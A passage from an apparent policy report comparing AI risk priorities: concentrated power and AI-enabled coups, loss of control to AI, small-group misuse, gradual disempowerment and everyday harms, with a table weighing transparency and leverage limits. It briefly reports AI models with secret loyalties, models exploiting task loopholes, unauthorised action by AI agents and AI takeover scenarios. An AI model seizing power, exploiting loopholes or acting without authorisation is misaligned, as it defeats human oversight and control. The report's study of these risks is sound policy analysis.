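The third response is to make the capability less harmful. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that favour defence without giving anyone more control over other people. His examples include secure software, cleaner indoor air and early detection of disease outbreaks. Air filters in a school can remove both natural and engineered viruses, and nobody has to identify an attacker. In a 2025 follow-up, Buterin also suggested that if stronger measures were necessary, governments could prepare a way to cut the world's available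 compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. This would apply to industrial-scale hardware, so it would still target a few actors.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general case for resilience. They oppose nonproliferation, meaning policies that try to limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. They argue that such policies get harder to enforce as costs fall and leave society dependent on a few providers whose failure would affect everyone. They would put defences where the harm happens. For example, a model may be unable to detect that a marketing email it is asked to write is meant for fraud, but an email provider can scan for suspicious messages whichever model wrote them.

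Their argument is strong for fraud and much of hacking, where defenders can learn from many small attacks. It is weaker for a pathogen, because the first successful attack could be catastrophic. It also relies on their expectation that AI will transform society over decades, which would give institutions time to adapt. If open models keep arriving four to seven months behind the frontier, a hospital with old software and no security staff may not be ready in time. Somebody also has to pay for better defenses before the threat is visible.

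For these reasons, resilience seems the best general response once a capability has spread, but it works best if governments start building it during the governance window. Governments can learn which defences to build first by overseeing the few actors who have the capability then. For pathogens, they can also shift oversight from AI developers to whoever controls the physical materials. Someone who downloads a model still needs DNA, and a modest number of companies sell it to order. Screening those orders, much as Bostrom suggested, would mean monitoring far fewer people than watching every computer that can run the model. Screening would protect less if cheap machines let people make the DNA themselves.

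## Whether concentrated power should be the main target

Screening DNA orders might stop a small group from building a pathogen, but it would do nothing about a president with a loyal robot army. Governments have limited staff and money, so they have to decide which dangers come first. The fifth premise puts what powerful actors might do through AI ahead of misuse by scattered individuals. People who defend it often run together three claims that need different evidence:

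- Concentrated power is a serious danger.
- Concentrated power is the gravest danger.
- Aiming oversight at powerful actors is the best policy, even if some other danger is graver.

The last claim could be true even if the one before it is false. The value of a policy depends on how much harm it prevents, and governments may be able to do very little about the worst danger.

### Why put power first?

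Some expert opinion supports calling the danger serious. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over the next five years. The survey had three rounds, and experts could revise their ratings after reading one another's reasons. They rated power centralisation among the five most severe risks, along with dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, and false information. It was also one of five risks to which they gave more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe even with practical precautions in place.

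The survey is weaker evidence about the exact ranking. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these may not be equally bad. Permanent authoritarian rule might be as bad as 100 million deaths, in which case the scale understates its severity. The panel also gave all 24 risks more than a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, so the percentages are better read as levels of worry than as forecasts.

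A stronger reason to make concentrated power the main target is that a seizure of power may be hard to reverse. *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, explains why AI could make a regime last. Strikes and uprisings lose their force once machines do the work and the fighting, and AI systems could go on enforcing a dictator's values after his death. A regime that dominated the world would also have no foreign rivals to fear. Such a regime could prevent social reform. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) argues that the abolition of slavery and women's suffrage both required people to shift the existing balance of power, which perfect surveillance might have made impossible.

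These arguments apply fully only in an almost completely automated world. A ruler who still needed several thousand technicians would have to worry about their loyalty, and the dictator of one country would still have to deal with neighbouring countries. Hadshar accepts that seizing one government could be a long way from controlling the future. She notes that no country currently earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1 per cent.

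Another reason to start with powerful actors is that there are few of them. Anyone planning to take over a state with AI would need frontier models, many chips or command of automated forces, so a regulator could list most of the actors who could plausibly attempt it. Saeri and colleagues found that experts gave general-purpose AI developers and governance bodies the most responsibility for addressing AI risks, although users and the public were the most vulnerable. That supports overseeing these few actors even for risks unrelated to seizing power.

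Extreme power concentration through AI is also a neglected subject. Hadshar knows of only a few dozen people working on it, and in September 2025 she knew of one public grant programme, worth $4 million. The first few million dollars may therefore achieve more here than in a crowded field, though she admits nobody yet knows which measures work.

### Power over workers and customers

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, reaches a similar priority without relying on the prospect of a coup. It argues that the industry's power over workers and the public is already the central problem, and that debate about existential risk is often remote from people's material lives. Grocery stores, online marketplaces and insurance brokers can use intimate personal data to set customers' prices, and employers can use it to set wages. The institute also cites DOGE,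 the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort associated with Elon Musk, where it contends that AI let officials claim efficiency while they dismantled public services and centralised power.

Its remedies rely heavily on organised opposition by workers and communities. Residents often bear the burdens of a data centre, such as pollution and higher energy bills, and the AI Now Institute calls the industry's evidence of local economic benefits speculative at best. Local activism in the Netherlands and Chile led to pauses in construction.

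This case has the advantage of not depending on predictions about what future AI will be able to do. But it often concerns different actors from the ones in this report's main proposals. An insurer that sets premiums with a small model may have no frontier AI, and a cap on training compute would not change its prices. Consumer and labour law would affect it more directly. The institute's argument is good evidence that power over people is a problem now, but much weaker evidence that governments should begin with the companies training the largest models.

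### How much do the remedies overlap?

Davidson argues that AI takeover, in which AI systems themselves seize control, resembles an AI-enabled coup closely enough that many of the same precautions work against both. An alignment audit can check whether a model has a secret loyalty or a goal that nobody intended. Strong internal security makes it harder for an executive or an AI system to tamper with the next model's training. Reports on a developer's best capabilities help outsiders prepare for either danger.

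Davidson also thinks coups deserve attention even if a human takeover would be only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people work on them. An example with invented numbers shows how overlap strengthens this argument. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is 10 per cent, the chance of a human seizure of power is 4 per cent, and the two would be equally bad:

- A programme aimed at AI takeover cuts that risk by a tenth, or 1 percentage point.
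- A programme aimed at powerful people cuts the risk of a seizure by a quarter, also 1 point. As a side effect, it cuts the risk of AI takeover by a twentieth, or another half point.

In this example, the programme aimed at powerful people prevents more harm, although it targets the smaller risk. If an AI takeover were twice as bad as a human one, the two programmes would be equally valuable, and if it were even worse, the AI takeover programme would be more valuable. The example also ignores any effect the AI takeover programme would have on coups. Alignment audits might belong in both programmes, in which case their benefits can't count in favour of either.

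Limiting concentrated power can conflict with reducing other AI risks, because one way to reduce those risks is to concentrate AI development. Hadshar acknowledges that a sole developer would have no competitors pushing it to skimp on safety, and that keeping dangerous capabilities with one actor would make misuse much less likely. But competition to become that developer could first make everyone more reckless.

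Research that makes a model do exactly what its operator wants would greatly reduce the risk of AI takeover, but it would also give someone plotting a coup more dependable help. An unreliable model might even deter a coup, since the plotter would worry that it might act against him. Researchers working on control therefore need to decide which orders a model should refuse, as well as how to make it obey.

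### Loss of control to AI

Scher and colleagues treat AI takeover as the main risk. They think humanity could probably survive economic disruption, war, misuse and extreme concentrations of power, but that an AI capable of permanently disempowering people is a "greater and more irreversible risk". Such an AI could cause human extinction to stop people from building a rival, or because its goals were incompatible with human survival.

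The paper's argument begins with how developers make AI systems. Nobody can set a model's goal by editing its weights or say with certainty how it will act in a new situation. Developers have also failed at easier problems, such as preventing users from getting around safeguards and models from exploiting loopholes in their tasks. The paper cites a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

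Much of this depends on systems more capable than today's. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews the main threat models, including Joe Carlsmith's model of AI that combines advanced capabilities, planning and awareness of its strategic position. The attack on Hugging Face makes unauthorised action by AI agents less hypothetical, but breaking into a company's computers is very different from holding power over a society that is trying to take it back.

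One reply is that a human ruler could be worse than an AI ruler. Davidson (2025) tentatively leans this way in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough research note. He points out that developers reward models for being helpful and honest, whereas evolution often rewarded people for selfishness. Someone willing to take over the world is also likely to be worse than the average person, and may be vengeful or sadistic.

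Davidson recognises that an AI willing to seize power would not be an average AI either, since a takeover would suggest that developers had at least partly failed to instil good values. He is also much less certain about AI values than human ones, and expects future models to spend more of their training on tasks that reward productivity instead of kindness. A commenter on the forum copy of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* replied that several people had already considered the question and concluded that a human takeover was probably better in expectation.

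The comparison is too uncertain to show that either outcome is worse, and it doesn't address which is more likely. Critics of the power-first approach rank AI takeover higher, and so do some people who want much more work on concentrated power. Hadshar reports that 80,000 Hours rates AI takeover as its top problem, ahead of extreme power concentration.

Concern about AI takeover can still lead to oversight of the same few companies. Scher and colleagues' agreement would restrict large training runs and inspect the data centres behind them, whether or not any executive wanted more power. The disagreement over the main danger affects the choice of remedy more than the choice of whom to inspect. Giving several parties access to a model is attractive if the main danger is human ambition, but if the danger is the model itself, they could all lose control of it.

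### Misuse by small groups

The case for putting misuse first is that AI can remove the need for expertise. Grey and Segerie warn that one motivated person with AI assistance might accomplish what used to take a team of specialists and a lot of money. There are far more potential attackers than frontier developers, and with a pathogen, only one of them has to succeed. Weapons and cyberattacks were also among the risks that Saeri's panel thought more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe even after precautions.

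Monitoring powerful actors can catch this danger only at the developer, when an auditor checks its tests for biological risks or a regulator asks about its safeguards. Neither the auditor nor the regulator can track a model after people have downloaded its weights.

But powerful actors can also misuse AI, and states have more money and weapons than any small group. In response to the argument for keeping capabilities with one actor, Hadshar points out that regulation, international coordination and technical safeguards can also reduce misuse.

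Monitoring powerful actors first is easier to defend when the threat is hacking, from which victims can usually recover, than when it is an engineered pathogen. A government that has to choose between auditing another AI developer and securing DNA synthesis should not put the audit first just because the developer is more powerful.

### Losing influence without a plot

People could also lose power without anyone trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60 per cent of GDP, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. Workers earn money, spend it on what they want and pay taxes, so businesses and governments have practical reasons to care about them.

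AI could gradually weaken this arrangement:

1. A company replaces workers with AI because it is cheaper or makes better decisions. Competitors follow or lose business.
2. Less income goes to workers, so human preferences have less influence over what the economy produces.
3. The government raises more of its revenue from AI profits and depends less on productive citizens.
4. Companies use their wealth to influence politics and culture, which makes it harder to slow the replacement of people.

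Even a benevolent chief executive faces the pressure in the first step, because a company that keeps people in every important decision may lose to one that does not.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose the economy triples while labour's share of income falls from 60 to 20 per cent. Total wages stay the same, so workers can buy as much as before, but they have lost relative influence. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy appears rich.

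*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many actors. It therefore places much of the necessary work in how society adopts AI and meets people's needs. Taxation, ownership and welfare could matter more than inspecting a few laboratories. Public shares in AI companies might spread income and votes, but they would not remove the competitive pressure to replace people with AI.

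The argument depends on the pressures continuing for a long time without an effective response, which is a weakness. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. People would also keep their votes for much of the process and could use them to tax AI or redistribute its profits. Kulveit and colleagues reply that each system can weaken the others, so economic losses may reduce political influence before voters act. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

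Hadshar argues that replacing workers with AI could concentrate power, because the owners of AI could gain much of the influence that workers lose. Kulveit and colleagues describe almost the same economic mechanism, but they think the owners might also lose control as they delegate more decisions to AI. Monitoring the owners can reveal who is gaining influence, but breaking up their companies might create more competitors with the same reason to replace people.

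### Harms that depend on the use

The remaining alternative is to give priority to the harm AI can already do in hiring, credit and policing. Grey and Segerie cite a database of more than 1,000 cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, including biased systems that disadvantaged job applicants and borrowers. They also warn that when an organisation automates such decisions, it removes employees who might have used their judgement to help the people affected. A loan officer can notice that an applicant missed payments after a stay in hospital, but an applicant assessed by an automated system may have no one to explain this to.

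Harms such as discrimination depend more on how a model is used than on the size of its developer. A bank can discriminate with a simple statistical model that cost almost nothing to train. The useful facts are the model's error rates for different groups and whether applicants can appeal, which a frontier developer's safety framework would not include.

Supporters of oversight aimed at powerful actors can accept all of this. A country can have both entity-based and use-based rules, with different agencies enforcing them. The two priorities compete mainly when a legislature has time for only one AI bill, or when an industry accepts frontier rules in exchange for a ban on state laws against discrimination. In policing, the two priorities may coincide, because a police force with automated surveillance is a powerful actor.

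### When regulation increases concentration

Critics of AI regulation argue that it can create the concentration of power it is supposed to prevent. That depends on whom the rule binds and for how long. Suppose two developers are equally advanced and a third is nine months behind. A six-month pause that applies to both leaders lets the third close the gap to three months. If the pause applies to only one leader, the other gains a six-month lead over it. Rules that permanently reserve the best models for approved companies are riskier still, because nobody else can catch up.

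A rule can also shift power instead of reducing it. Hadshar warns that closer government oversight might prevent a company from seizing power but make it easier for officials to do so. Publicity about the danger could also backfire by giving ambitious people the idea of seizing power or persuading each side to act before its rival does. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement creates some authoritarian risk, though they think the present course creates more.

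The criticism is right about some leverage limits, but it does not apply to all regulation, because disclosure duties give officials little new power over anyone.

### What if correction still works?

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that concentrated power alone is not enough to show that a catastrophe will happen. Someone who predicts one also has to explain how a powerful actor's influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. A company with 20 per cent of a country's AI compute could be more dangerous than one with 60 per cent if the smaller company ran the army's weapons and nobody could switch them off, while the larger one remained under the control of courts and shareholders.

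This test is useful because it separates a large market share from a lasting loss of freedom. It also shows what oversight needs to protect: the ability of courts to enforce their rulings, of employees to refuse unlawful orders, and of voters to replace a government. A regulator that watched only market share could miss the loss of any of these.

But institutions that can correct abuses of power today may not be able to later. Automation could weaken several of them at once, and by the time an abuse is obvious, the people who might have stopped it may no longer have the means. Sienicki and Sienicki also caution that spreading power more widely is not automatically safe, because someone still has to govern what the new holders do with it. The ability to correct also matters for AI takeover and gradual disempowerment, which become permanent only if people can't regain control.

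### Five dangers and two tools

The table applies transparency requirements and leverage limits to each danger. Some cells have two answers because a cap on everyone's training compute works very differently from a rule that makes a developer share its best model.

| Danger | Transparency requirements | Leverage limits |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated power | **Helps:** outsiders can learn who controls the best AI while they still have the power to object. | **Helps** if an actor must depend on others. **Makes worse** if the enforcer gains unchecked control. |
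| Loss of control to AI | **Helps:** auditors may find dangerous behaviour that the developer missed or played down. | **Helps** if a cap stops dangerous training. **Makes worse** if forced sharing gives more actors a model they cannot control. |
| Misuse by small groups | **Helps** before release, by exposing weak safeguards. **Does nothing** to reveal what someone does with downloaded weights. | **Helps** if a cap keeps anyone from training the model. **Makes worse** if sharing gives attackers more chances to obtain it. |
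| Gradual disempowerment | **Helps** a little: figures on automation give voters earlier warning, but competitors still have a reason to replace people. | **Helps** if a general cap slows automation. **Makes worse** if a breakup adds competitors under the same pressure. |
| Everyday harms in hiring, credit and policing | **Does nothing** if only frontier developers report. **Helps** if the bank, employer or police force must disclose errors. | **Does nothing** in most cases, because a small, cheap model can still treat people unfairly. |
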